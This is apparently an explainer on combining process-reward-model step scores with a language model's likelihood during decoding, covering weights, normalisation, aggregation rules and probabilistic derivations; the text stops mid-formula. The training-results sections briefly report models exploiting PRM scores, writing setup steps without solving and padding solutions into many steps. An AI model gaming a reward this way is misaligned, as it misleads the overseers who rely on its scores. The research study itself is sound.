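# Adding process-reward scores to a language model's likelihood during decoding: the bonus weight and its effect on accuracy

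## Likelihood, step scores and search: the background

Large language models often solve problems by writing out their reasoning step by step. The same model can write many different solutions to one problem, so a system needs a rule for choosing among them. The oldest rule picks the solution with the highest likelihood, which is the probability the language model assigns to it. A newer rule uses a second model, called a process reward model (PRM), to score each step of the reasoning. A system can combine the two by adding up the step scores, multiplying the sum by a chosen number (the bonus weight), and adding the result to the logarithm of the solution's likelihood. The choice then depends only on likelihood when the weight is zero, and almost entirely on the step scores when the weight is very large.

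### How a language model assigns probability to a solution

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the problem and everything written so far, and a decoding procedure picks one. The probability of a whole solution is the product of these token probabilities. Because a product of several hundred numbers below one is extremely small, programs work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

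log p(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Here x is the problem and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the solution. The total is the sequence log-likelihood, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 have a joint probability of 0.36. Their logarithms are −0.11, −0.69 and −0.22, which add up to −1.02. A log-likelihood is never above zero, and a difference of one nat between two solutions means one is about 2.7 times as probable as the other.

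No token can raise a solution's total log-probability, so long solutions tend to score below short ones. Many systems therefore divide the total by some function of length. Evans, Ganesh and Ardon (2026), in *Entropy-informed Decoding*, divide it by the number of tokens raised to an adjustable power, and note that a reward model can be added to their search.

An arithmetic problem illustrates the uses and limits of likelihood. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes muffins with 4, and sells the rest for 2 dollars each. How much does she earn a day? The answer is 9 × 2 = 18 dollars. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) uses this problem to illustrate its method, but the probabilities below are invented.

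| Solution | Reasoning steps | Probability | Log-likelihood | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 − 3 = 13 eggs left after breakfast. / 13 × 2 = 26. | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | −1.20 | 26 dollars |
| B | Janet uses 3 + 4 = 7 eggs. / 16 − 7 = 9, and 9 × 2 = 18. | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | −1.31 | 18 dollars |
| C | 16 − 3 = 13 eggs left after breakfast. / 13 − 4 = 9 left after baking. / 9 × 2 = 18. | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09 | −2.41 | 18 dollars |

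Solution A is the most probable, but it is wrong because it leaves out the muffins. Its second step is a fluent, ordinary continuation that multiplies a count of eggs by a price. The correct continuation in solution C is only a third as likely at that point.

Real models behave this way too. In *GRACE*, Khalifa, Logeswaran and colleagues (2023) gave the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model a grade-school problem with the correct beginning of a solution, and ranked candidate next steps by their average token probability. The top candidates were all incorrect, and the correct step had a much lower probability. They attribute this partly to training, because learning to predict the next word doesn't explicitly teach a model to reason validly.

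*When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) compared log-probability with correctness across six benchmarks and three families of open models. Across the different questions of one benchmark, models were usually more often correct when their answers had a high probability. That is little help in decoding, where the competing solutions all answer the same question. Among 32 responses to a single prompt, the correlations scattered evenly around zero, so the likelier response was about as often worse as better. Only MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, had a positive average correlation. The correlation also tended to be higher on prompts that the model mostly got right. Likelihood therefore carries some information in mathematics, where most work on PRMs takes place, but it is least informative on the questions that the model often gets wrong, where a system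 most needs help.

### Reasoning steps and process reward models

A reasoning step is a stretch of a written solution that a scorer treats as one unit. The boundaries between steps are a convention. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, fine-tuned their language model to put each step on its own line so that a program could split a solution at the line breaks. Other systems treat a whole paragraph as a step. For any method that adds up step scores, the convention determines how many scores there are to add.

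A PRM takes in the problem, the steps so far and the newest step, and puts out a number for that step. In the usual design the number lies between 0 and 1. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, write it as

r_t = σ(f(x, s₁, …, s_t))

where x is the problem, s₁ to s_t are the steps up to and including the newest, f is a neural network with a single output, and σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Designers usually intend the score as the probability that the step is correct, though some PRMs instead estimate the chance that the solution will end in the right answer. Newer, generative PRMs first write out a critique of the step and then give their score, often as the probability of the word "yes" relative to "no".

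A good PRM might give 0.95 to the first step of solution A, which is true, and 0.10 to the second, where the reasoning goes wrong. It might give the three steps of solution C scores of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.97.

According to *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), an outcome reward model reads the problem and the complete response and returns one probability that the final answer is correct, whereas a PRM returns a probability for each step given the steps before it. An outcome model might also give solution A a low score, but that score would not show that the muffins were missing, and it would come only after the language model had finished writing. Lightman and colleagues note that outcome models usually learn from automatic checks of the final answer, which mark a solution as correct even when it reached the right number through faulty reasoning.

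### Ways of choosing a solution

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every position and never revises an earlier choice. If we treat each step of the egg problem as a single move, greedy decoding first picks "13 eggs left" (probability 0.5 against 0.3) and then "13 × 2 = 26" (0.6 against 0.2), which leads to solution A.

Beam search keeps several partial texts at once. At each step it extends all of them by one token, ranks the extensions by cumulative log-likelihood and keeps only the best few. If it keeps just one, this is greedy decoding. In the egg problem, a beam of two would keep both opening steps but still return solution A, because A is the most probable of the three. A wider search can find more probable solutions that greedy decoding misses, but it doesn't help when the most probable solution is wrong.

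Best-of-N sampling draws N complete solutions at random from the language model and keeps the one with the highest score. The method works with any scorer. If the scorer is the model's own likelihood, the method keeps solution A whenever A is among the N samples. If it is a PRM with scores like those above, solution C ranks above solution A whether the step scores are combined by taking their product, average or minimum, so the method never keeps A when C is also in the sample.

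Majority voting needs no scorer. The system samples many solutions and returns the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. Solutions B and C differ in their working but both reach 18 dollars, and their combined probability is 0.36, while solution A reaches 26 dollars with a probability of 0.30. With enough samples, majority voting therefore returns 18 dollars, even though A is the most probable single solution. With only five or ten samples, it could easily return 26 dollars instead.

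Wang and colleagues introduced this method as self-consistency. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4% with 40 samples per question. They also tried weighting each vote by the solution's probability. Accuracy was 74.1% with length-normalised probabilities, about the same as with plain voting, but fell to 59.9% with raw probabilities. The normalised probabilities of different solutions to the same question were so close that the weights hardly changed the vote count. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model could not distinguish well between its correct and incorrect solutions, and they think this is why earlier researchers had trained separate models to re-rank them.

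Step-level beam search moves the pruning from tokens to reasoning steps and usually hands the ranking to a PRM. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, describe a version with two settings, N and M:

1. Sample N candidate first steps from the language model.
2. Score each one with the PRM.
3. Keep the N/M candidates with the highest scores.
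4. Sample M next steps from each survivor, which brings the total back to N, and return to scoring.

The loop runs until the solutions are complete or the search reaches a limit, which Snell and colleagues set at 40 rounds. In the egg problem with N = 4 and M = 2, the four sampled openings might be the two in the table and two that misread the question. The PRM gives the two misreadings low scores, so the search drops them and samples two continuations of each remaining opening. It then drops "13 × 2 = 26", which scores 0.10, and keeps "13 − 4 = 9". Unlike best-of-N, the search drops the mistake before generating any steps that build on it.

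When the search ends, the system must choose among several finished solutions. Snell and colleagues add up the PRM's final scores for all solutions that share an answer and return the answer with the largest total. The system in *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) picks the solution with the highest weighted sum of step scores.

The choice of scorer can determine whether widening the beam in such a search raises or lowers accuracy. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) ran the same step-level beam search with two different scorers on 5,975 questions from ten subjects, using three language models of seven to eight billion parameters. One scorer was perplexity, a length-normalised form of the model's own likelihood. With this scorer, widening the beam from one to four left Qwen2.5's accuracy unchanged to within 0.1 points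 and lowered Llama 3.1's by 5.4 points and Mistral's by 3.9. The other scorer was an openly available PRM, with which the same widening raised accuracy by 3.4 points for Qwen2.5, 6.2 for Llama 3.1 and 8.9 for Mistral.

Perplexity was computed over the whole text so far, while the PRM score covered only the latest step. This difference is unlikely to explain a gap this large and in the same direction for all three models. However, Dalal and colleagues tested each scorer alone, so their result doesn't show whether adding likelihood to a PRM could improve accuracy.

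In PRM-guided searches of this kind, likelihood affects the choice of steps only indirectly. It determines which steps the language model is likely to generate, so a correct step with a very low probability may never reach the PRM. Once the candidates have been generated, their probabilities no longer affect which one is chosen. Adding the step scores to the log-likelihood makes the choice depend on both.

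### Where additive bonuses come from

Engineers in speech recognition and machine translation were adding weighted scores together long before anyone applied the idea to written reasoning. A speech recogniser has to find words that match the sound and also make a plausible sentence, and separate models commonly judge the two. The decoder in *Fully Convolutional Speech Recognition* (2018) looks for the transcription W that maximises

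acoustic score + α · log P(W) + β · (number of words in W)

less a penalty for silences. P(W) is the probability that a language model gives to the word sequence, and α and β are weights chosen by the designer. The β term is a word insertion reward, a fixed bonus for every word. Without some such correction, a system that adds up log-probabilities can lean towards short outputs. *Listen, Attend and Spell* (2015) reports a small bias of this kind in a neural speech recogniser and corrects it by dividing by the number of characters. It then adds a weighted language-model score, with a weight that can be set on held-out recordings.

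In machine translation, Och and Ney (2002) generalized the recipe in *Discriminative Training and Maximum Entropy Models for Statistical Machine Translation*. They treated each source of knowledge about a translation as a "feature function" in a single model, so that new ones could be added without redesigning the model. The core terms in later systems were a language model, which scored the fluency of the output, and a translation model, which scored how well the output matched the source sentence.

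A PRM bonus has the same additive form as a word insertion reward, but it is added for each reasoning step instead of each word. Its size depends on the PRM's estimate of the step, whereas a word insertion reward is the same for every word.

Researchers began using the weighted sum for reasoning in 2023. Khalifa and colleagues sampled several candidates for each next step and ranked them by a weighted sum of the step's log-probability and the score of a separate model trained to tell correct steps from incorrect ones. Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, used a step's log-probability as one of several rewards in a tree search. They found it essential for planning how to rearrange stacks of blocks but not very helpful in mathematics, so the best weight for likelihood may well differ from task to task.

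In the egg problem, the wrong solution A leads the correct solution B by only about 0.1 nats, so even a small bonus for sound steps would reverse their order. A leads solution C, which is also correct, by 1.2 nats, and a small bonus might not be enough to close that gap. But a PRM also makes mistakes, so a weight large enough to offset the low likelihood of every improbable correct step will also promote some improbable wrong ones. The choice of weight determines how much each scorer counts when the two disagree about which solution is best.

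## Writing the combined score so that its two parts are comparable

Evans and colleagues write the combined score as

F = F_LL + λR

where F_LL is the log-likelihood score, R is the sum of the step scores and λ is the bonus weight. They added scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a PRM with seven billion parameters, to the log-likelihoods of the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Accuracy on 50 competition problems was 32% without the bonus and 36% at weights of 0.05 and 0.1.

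The two terms have different units. F_LL is in nats, while R is roughly a count of steps, reduced for poor ones. The bonus weight λ sets how many nats one point of step score adds to the combined score. At λ = 0.1, one extra point makes up for a solution being about 10% less probable. How strong this bonus is depends on how a system calculates F_LL and R, and published formulas differ on both.

### The weight at which the choice changes

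Suppose a system has to choose between two solutions to the same problem, P and Q. Each has 200 tokens and six steps. P has a log-likelihood of −41.0 and step scores that sum to 4.2. Q has a log-likelihood of −41.3 and step scores that sum to 5.4. Without a bonus, P wins by 0.3 nats. Q wins when

−41.3 + 5.4λ > −41.0 + 4.2λ

which simplifies to 1.2λ > 0.3, or λ > 0.25. In general, the choice between two candidates flips at

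λ* = (log-likelihood gap) / (step-score gap)

where the first gap is the lead of the likelier candidate and the second is the lead of the candidate that the PRM scores higher. If one candidate leads on both measures, no positive weight changes the order.

Every pair of candidates has its own λ*. For a fixed set of complete solutions, each combined score is a straight line in λ, with the log-likelihood as its intercept and R as its slope. Raising the weight can therefore only move the choice to a candidate with a higher R. Among N candidates, the choice changes at most N − 1 times, and it stays the same for all weights between two consecutive changes.

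### Length normalisation

Dividing the log-likelihood by length changes λ*. With the average log-likelihood per token, P scores −0.205 and Q scores −0.2065. The likelihood gap shrinks from 0.3 to 0.0015, but the step-score gap is still 1.2, so λ* falls from 0.25 to 0.00125.

At λ = 0.1, the two systems select different answers. With totals, P scores −40.58 and Q scores −40.76, so the bonus does not change the selection of P. With per-token averages, P scores 0.215 and Q scores 0.334, so the bonus changes the selection to Q. This happens because the weighted difference in step scores, which favors Q, is 80 times the difference in likelihood, which favors P. Dividing the step scores by 200 as well would bring λ* back to 0.25.

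Evans and colleagues describe two normalisations. The pseudocode for their search divides the total by the length raised to the power α. In an appendix on alternative scores, they instead divide each token's log-probability by the token's position raised to the power α and sum the results. The table shows how each normalisation affects the choice between P and Q.

| Form of the log-likelihood | Gap between P and Q | λ* |
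|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Total divided by the square root of length (α = 0.5) | 0.0212 | 0.0177 |
| Total divided by length (α = 1) | 0.0015 | 0.00125 |
| Each token divided by its position (α = 1), with the gap spread evenly over the tokens | 0.0088 | 0.0073 |

Dividing each token's log-probability by its position makes the opening of a solution count far more than the rest. With α = 1, a token with a log-probability of −3 nats lowers the score by 0.3 if it is the tenth token and by 0.02 if it is the 150th. Dividing the total by the solution's length instead makes the same token lower the score by 0.015 wherever it appears in a 200-token solution.

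The exponent α used with the reported weights is unknown. The paper gives α = 1 only as an example in its table of notation, and neither the paper nor the conference page where Evans and colleagues present the work links to code. The value matters because, if the search divides the total by length to the power α, a weight of 0.1 leaves P ahead when α is below about 0.17 and selects Q when α is higher. Anyone who wants to reuse a weight of 0.05 or 0.1 would first have to find out how strong it is in their own system.

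### Scores per token and scores per step

The formula also doesn't specify how many scores go into R. Evans and colleagues index the bonus by token, from the first to the last, but a PRM scores reasoning steps. They call the bonus a per-step reward, which could mean one score per reasoning step or one per token, because they also use "step" for the generation of a single token.

One option is to attach each score to the token that ends the step and give every other token zero. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) do this in *Stop Summation* when they use a PRM to train a language model. R is then the sum of the step scores and can't exceed 6 for a six-step solution. Another option is to copy each step's score to all of its tokens. If the steps of P and Q are equally long, the sums for P and Q become 140 and 180, and λ* on total log-likelihoods falls from 0.25 to 0.0075. Copying also gives long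 steps more influence than short ones, whether or not they matter more to the argument.

The rest of this section assumes one score per reasoning step.

### The pull towards more steps

A sum of positive scores grows with every step. Ten mediocre steps scored 0.7 each add up to 7.0, while six good steps scored 0.95 each add up to 5.7. The mean, the minimum, the product and the last score all rank the six-step solution higher.

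The table also gives λ* for two solutions to the egg problem. Solution A is wrong and has step scores of 0.95 and 0.10. Solution C is correct, has step scores of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.97, and trails A by 1.20 nats.

| Aggregation rule | Ten steps at 0.70 | Six steps at 0.95 | λ* for egg solutions A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 7.0 | 5.7 | 0.67 |
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.95 | 2.81 |
| Minimum | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.43 |
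| Product | 0.03 | 0.74 | 1.56 |
| Last score | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.38 |

The sum needs the smallest weight to select the correct egg solution, partly because C has three steps and A has two. The extra step helps the correct answer here, but it would help a wrong answer just as much.

Using total log-likelihoods counteracts this pull. At P's average of −0.205 nats per token, an additional step of 20 tokens lowers the log-likelihood by 4.1 nats and adds at most λ to the bonus, so padding a solution can raise the combined score only if the weight is above 4.1. With per-token averages, an additional step doesn't lower the likelihood term as long as its tokens are about as probable as the others, so the step raises the combined score at any positive weight. The pull is therefore strongest when the likelihood is averaged but the step scores are summed.

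The range of the scores also matters. Suppose the PRM's output is rescaled from 0–1 to −1–1 by doubling each score and subtracting one. The ten-step solution now scores 0.4 per step, for a total of 4.0, while the six-step solution scores 0.9 per step, for a total of 5.4. The order reverses even though the PRM itself hasn't changed, because subtracting a constant from every score lowers the total more for a solution with more steps. Part of each original 0–1 score therefore acts like a word insertion reward, added for every step regardless of its quality.

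Multiplying the step scores favours short solutions, because a product of numbers below one shrinks with each added step. If the other scores stay the same, deleting one of six steps that each score 0.95 raises the product from 0.74 to 0.77, even if the step was necessary. The geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product for n steps, stays at 0.95. *StrictPRMBench* (2026) tested this by deleting necessary steps from solutions and selecting from fixed pools of candidates. The deletions changed which candidate was selected more often under the product than under the geometric mean in all 14 pairings of a model checkpoint with a benchmark. Such a change doesn't always produce a wrong answer, because a solution can lose a necessary step and keep its correct final answer.

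A mean step score can remain high despite a fatal error if the solution has many easy steps. *ScalePRM* (2025) found that using the mean in reinforcement learning can also encourage padding. When the average step score made up 40% of the reward, models broke simple operations into many small steps to raise the share of correct ones. Under a different scheme that divided rewards by the number of steps, models put the whole solution into one step and received the full score.

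The best rule seems to depend on what the scores mean. According to *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which introduced the PRM that Evans and colleagues used, the product and the minimum suit scores that give the probability that a step is correct. If each score instead estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, the estimates overlap heavily, and multiplying them counts the same information several times. For PRMs of this kind, the last score selected better solutions than the product or the minimum. The product and the minimum did better for PRMs trained on labels from human annotators or a language model judge. Similarly, *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found that the last score did poorly with PRMs trained on human step labels and much better with PRMs trained on automatically generated ones.

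Elsewhere the differences are small. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compared the last score with the product when choosing among eight solutions. For Llama-3.2-1B, average accuracy was 24.7% with the last score and 23.7% with the product. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 42.1% with both. In *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025), the mean did slightly better than the minimum, and the maximum did badly, since one excellent step can't make up for a mistake elsewhere. None of these four comparisons includes the plain sum, so they don't directly show how well it selects solutions.

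### Adding up changes instead of levels

For PRMs that estimate the chance of eventual success, there is a way to keep a sum and remove the pull towards more steps. Let v₀ be the estimate before the first step and v_k the estimate after step k. Instead of adding up the estimates, the system adds up the changes between them:

(v₁ − v₀) + (v₂ − v₁) + … + (v_K − v_{K−1}) = v_K − v₀

In this telescoping sum, every intermediate estimate appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the last and the first remain.

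Suppose the estimate starts at 0.50 and moves to 0.60, 0.55 and 0.90 over three steps. The three levels add up to 2.05 and the changes add up to 0.40. Inserting a step that only restates the first one, leaving the estimate at 0.60, would raise the sum of the levels to 2.65 but leave the sum of the changes at 0.40.

All candidates for one problem share the same v₀, so ranking them by total change is the same as ranking them by their last score. Because v_K lies between 0 and 1, the PRM bonuses of two candidates can't differ by more than λ, however many steps the candidates contain.

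Two methods for training reasoning models use differences in this way. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) estimates the accuracy a model would reach from each point in a solution and rewards the change from one step to the next. The estimates are never negative, so rewarding them directly could not penalise a useless step. The estimate often stayed the same for many steps, which left most rewards at zero, so the method looks a limited number of steps ahead and credits earlier steps with a discounted part of a later change. Zero rewards are a problem in training because each step needs its own signal, but they do no harm when a system compares totals.

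The "Delta" mechanism in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reverses the order and subtracts the next step's score from the current step's. The rewards from any step onwards then add up to that step's score, so a model can't increase that total by adding steps later.

Score differences work poorly with PRMs that judge each step separately. If such a PRM gives three steps 0.95, 0.10 and 0.95, the change from the first to the last is zero, which doesn't reflect the error in the middle step. Taking the minimum score would give 0.10, which does reflect it.

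### Sums and minimums in training

The clearest experiment on summing step scores comes from training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step's credit is the sum of its own reward and all later rewards. Cheng and colleagues compared this with using the minimum of those rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 mathematics problems, using a PRM they had trained on human step labels.

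With sums, training collapsed at model update 25. By update 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks had dropped to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. With minimums, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates, and the best saved version reached 49.3%, or 53.3% when a tenth of the problems also had an automatic check of the final answer.

The PRM gave high scores to steps in which the model laid out its thinking before solving anything. When credit was the sum of the step scores, training reinforced those steps, and the model learned to write them without solving the problem. Cheng and colleagues attribute the instability to the range of the sum, which grows with the number of steps, whereas a minimum stays within the range of a single score.

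This result probably overstates the danger for decoding. Training changes the model that writes the solutions, so a small bias in the score can compound over many updates. During decoding the base model stays fixed, and a biased sum can only affect which of its candidates is chosen. Using the minimum did not fully remove the problem from training. When the PRM was the only source of reward, the model was exploiting the PRM's scores again by step 270.

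To put a minimum into software that expects a sum, Cheng and colleagues multiply each score r_i by a weight:

w_i = exp(−r_i/T) / [exp(−r₁/T) + … + exp(−r_n/T)]

T controls how strongly the weights concentrate on the lowest score. At T = 0.1, the value they used, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 give a weighted sum of 0.201, almost exactly the minimum. They also used this sum to select from 1,024 sampled answers per question, which gave 62.6% accuracy on the MATH benchmark, compared with 57.4% for majority voting on the same answers. The sum could also serve as R in the combined score.

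### Converting between published weights

Some researchers divide a fixed total weight between the two terms. Khalifa and colleagues rank candidate next steps by

(1 − β) log p + βD

where p is the base model's probability for the step and D is the score from their correctness model. Dividing the expression by 1 − β doesn't change the ranking, as long as β is below one, and it gives log p + λD with

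λ = β / (1 − β)

The best values of β, found by searching on development questions for each task, ranged from 0.5 to 0.8, which correspond to bonus weights of λ = 1 and λ = 4. At β = 1 the likelihood has no effect on the combined score, which no finite λ can reproduce.

These weights are numerically far larger than the 0.05 and 0.1 of Evans and colleagues, but whether they give the step score more influence depends on the missing exponent. If Evans and colleagues used total log-likelihoods, one point of step score was worth at most 0.1 nats in their system and at least 1 nat in the other. If they used per-token averages, weights of 0.05 and 0.1 on a 200-token solution would correspond to weights of 10 and 20 on the total log-likelihood, well above the range that Khalifa and colleagues found best. The score ranges also differ. D runs from −1 to 1, so at the same λ it can separate two candidate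 steps by twice as much as a score between 0 and 1.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *∇-Reasoner*, instead write the combined score as a loss, −λr − log p. Minimising it is the same as maximising log p + λr. They use the total log-likelihood and a single reward r for the whole answer, so splitting a step in two adds no reward. However, r can be any real number, and a reward model whose outputs span a range ten times as wide needs a λ one tenth the size to have the same effect.

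### Adding a probability or its logarithm

If a PRM's score is a probability, a system can add the score or its logarithm. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the process reward as the logarithm of the probability that the step is correct. This puts both terms of the combined score in nats.

The two versions penalize bad steps very differently. When the system adds probabilities, lowering a step's score from 1 to 0.01 reduces the combined score by 0.99λ, and no single step can reduce it by more than λ. When the system adds logarithms, the same change reduces the combined score by 4.6λ, lowering the step's score to 0.001 reduces it by 6.9λ, and the penalty has no upper limit.

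For example, one ten-step solution might have nine steps at 0.95 and one at 0.01, while another has ten steps at 0.85. Adding the probabilities gives 8.56 and 8.50, so the solution with an almost certain error ranks higher. Adding the logarithms gives −5.07 and −1.63, so it ranks far lower. The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product, so one very low score acts almost as a veto. This is useful when the PRM is right about the error, but when it fails to recognise an unusual but valid step, it rejects a correct solution, and good scores on the other steps can't make up for the low one.

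Logarithms also reverse the bias towards more steps, since an additional step can never raise the total. They break one of the conditions for Evans and colleagues' theoretical guarantees, that the reward for each step stays within fixed limits. A designer can restore a limit by treating every score below 0.01 as 0.01, which caps the penalty at 4.6λ per step.

Khalifa and colleagues began with a formula that multiplies a step's likelihood by its probability of being correct, so the combined score would include the logarithm of that probability. They replaced the logarithm with D, a score their model learned by comparing correct steps with incorrect ones. In one test, they instead trained the model as an ordinary correct-or-incorrect classifier and used its probability as D, without taking the logarithm. Accuracy on GSM8K development questions was 16.8%, compared with 38.2% for the comparison-based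 score. They attribute the gap to the training method. But the change also halved the range of D and used a probability where their derivation calls for a logarithm, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from how the score entered the formula.

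## The probability distribution behind the weighted sum

Evans and colleagues treat the step scores as a small, bounded addition to the log-likelihood, and argue that the guarantees for their search still hold as long as the bonus does not dominate. They limit the size of the bonus, but do not derive their formula from a probability model or say what the total measures. Two standard derivations give the total a meaning, and they lead to different formulas.

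### Conditioning on correctness

Suppose a PRM's score r is the probability that a step s is correct, given the problem and the steps before it. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the step given that it is correct:

p(s | correct) = p(s) · p(correct | s) / p(correct)

Every term is conditional on the problem and the earlier steps. The base model supplies p(s) and the PRM supplies p(correct | s) = r. The denominator is the chance that the model's next step is correct, whatever that step turns out to be. It is the same for every candidate, so it does not affect their ranking. Taking logarithms leaves

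log p(s) + log r

with a weight of exactly 1 on the second term. This is the form from which Khalifa and colleagues began.

In the egg problem, after "13 eggs left", the base model gives "13 × 2 = 26" a probability of 0.6 and "13 − 4 = 9" a probability of 0.2. The PRM scores them 0.10 and 0.94. Multiplying each probability by its score gives 0.06 and 0.188, so the correct step is about three times as probable as the wrong one under Bayes' rule. Adding the raw scores to the log-probabilities at a weight of 1 gives −0.41 for the wrong step and −0.67 for the correct one, so the wrong step still ranks higher.

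A different weight can repair this pair but not every pair. For two scores a and b, the raw difference has the same effect as the logarithmic one only when

λ = (log a − log b) / (a − b)

For two candidates, the bonus weight that matches Bayes' rule is the difference between the natural logs of their PRM scores divided by the difference between the scores. This weight is 2.67 for scores of 0.94 and 0.10, but 1.08 for 0.95 and 0.90. It is above 1 for any two different scores between 0 and 1, so with total log-likelihoods, weights of 0.05 and 0.1 give a PRM much less influence than Bayes' rule would.

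That comparison assumes a calibrated PRM, meaning that about 80% of the steps it scores at 0.8 are correct. If a PRM is overconfident, a weight of 1 on log r gives it too much influence, and a lower weight may work better.

If each step score r is the probability that the step is correct given that all earlier steps are correct, the product of the scores is the probability that every step in the solution is correct. The Bayes score is then log p(y) plus the sum of log r over the steps.

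Many PRMs instead estimate the probability that a partial solution will lead to a correct answer. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes a common way to label their training data, by sampling several completions of a partial solution and recording how many reach the correct answer. If v is the score from a PRM trained on such labels, Bayes' rule makes a partial solution's probability, given eventual success, proportional to its likelihood times its latest v. The earlier scores do not appear in this formula, which fits the finding that the last score works better than the product of all the scores for PRMs of this kind.

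### Trading reward against distance from the base model

The other derivation starts from a goal. Let p be the base model's distribution over complete solutions and q any other distribution over them. The goal is a q with a high expected reward that stays close to p:

maximise E_q[R(y)] − β · KL(q ‖ p)

KL(q ‖ p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log q(y) − log p(y) over solutions drawn from q. It is zero when q and p are identical. The constant β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence from the base model.

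The solution is the tilted distribution

π(y) = p(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, rearrange this definition as R(y) = β[log π(y) − log p(y) + log Z] and substitute it into the objective. The log p terms cancel, leaving

β log Z − β · KL(q ‖ π)

Only the second part depends on q, and it reaches its best value, zero, when q equals π. In *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a Lagrange multiplier to obtain the same result for a system that recommends items on the Chinese video platform Kuaishou.

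The logarithm of the tilted distribution is

log π(y) = log p(y) + R(y)/β − log Z

Z is the same for all solutions to a problem, so ranking them by log p + λR, with λ = 1/β, gives the same order as ranking them by their tilted probability. Raising a solution's reward by one point multiplies its probability relative to the others by e^λ.

As λ approaches zero, the penalty for diverging from the base model outweighs the reward, and π approaches the base model. As λ grows without limit, all the probability moves to the highest-reward solutions that the base model can produce. Likelihood then affects only how the probability is divided among solutions tied for the highest reward.

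Unlike Bayes' rule, this derivation works for any reward and any positive weight, including raw step scores, but it does not justify maximising their sum. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, the sum is the expected number of correct steps, which is why it tends to favour longer solutions. If R is instead the logarithm of the probability that the whole solution is correct, the tilted distribution at λ = 1 is exactly the Bayes result. Yang and colleagues also avoid adding raw probabilities by first converting their reward model's output to log-odds.

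The derivation also requires the total log-likelihood. If the score uses the per-token average instead, the weight on R relative to the total log-likelihood grows with the solution's length. No single λ then applies to solutions of different lengths, and the ranking may not match the one given by the base model's distribution tilted by R.

### The top-scoring solution can be unrepresentative

The solution with the highest combined score is the mode, or most probable member, of the tilted distribution. It may have only a small share of the total probability, especially when a correct argument can be written in many ways.

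Suppose the base model can write only eleven solutions to the egg problem. It writes solution A, whose answer is 26 dollars, with probability 0.55. The other ten are rewordings of solution C, whose answer is 18 dollars, and each has probability 0.045. The step scores sum to 1.05 for A and 2.86 for each version of C.

| λ | Answer of the top-scoring solution | Tilted probability of A | Total tilted probability of 18 dollars |
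|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 dollars | 55% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 26 dollars | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| 0.5 | 26 dollars | 33% | 67% |
| 1 | 26 dollars | 17% | 83% |
| 2 | 18 dollars | 3% | 97% |

At λ = 1, solution A has twice the probability of any single version of C, so it has the highest combined score. Yet five out of six samples from the tilted distribution would give the correct answer. For all weights between about 0.11 and 1.38, the top-scoring solution is wrong but most samples would be correct. A designer who looked only at the top-scoring solution would see no benefit from the bonus until the weight reached about 1.38.

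A system can use the rest of the distribution by voting. If it draws its solutions from the base model, it gives each sample a weight of exp(λR) and adds up the weights for each answer. In 20 samples, we would expect about eleven copies of A and nine versions of C. At λ = 1 their total weights are about 31 and 157, so C's answer, 18 dollars, wins, although it would lose an unweighted vote. The weights leave out the log-likelihood because probable solutions already appear more often in the sample, and including it would count likelihood twice.

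Soft best-of-N picks one of N samples at random, using the same weights. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (Bu, Huang et al., 2025) reports that the method's output distribution approaches the tilted distribution with an error proportional to 1/N.

Another way to sample is to revise one solution repeatedly. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation*, start with the best of four responses, cut it at a random point and let the base model rewrite everything after the cut. They always accept a rewrite with a higher reward. If the reward falls by d, they accept the rewrite with probability exp(−λd), where λ is the weight they call β. The base model's likelihoods cancel out of this rule because the base model proposes the rewrites. After enough repetitions, the procedure samples from the tilted distribution.

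This method raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on benchmarks with objective answers from 0.398 with ordinary decoding to 0.557. Some of the gain may come from starting with the best of four responses. The reward model scored whole responses, so the result does not test a sum of step scores.

### What sampling one step at a time requires

For a finished solution, the combined score needs only quantities that the system already has. Partial solutions are harder, because the tilted probability of a prefix is the sum over every way of completing it. That sum is proportional to p(prefix) · V(prefix), where

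V(prefix) = E[exp(λR(y)) | prefix]

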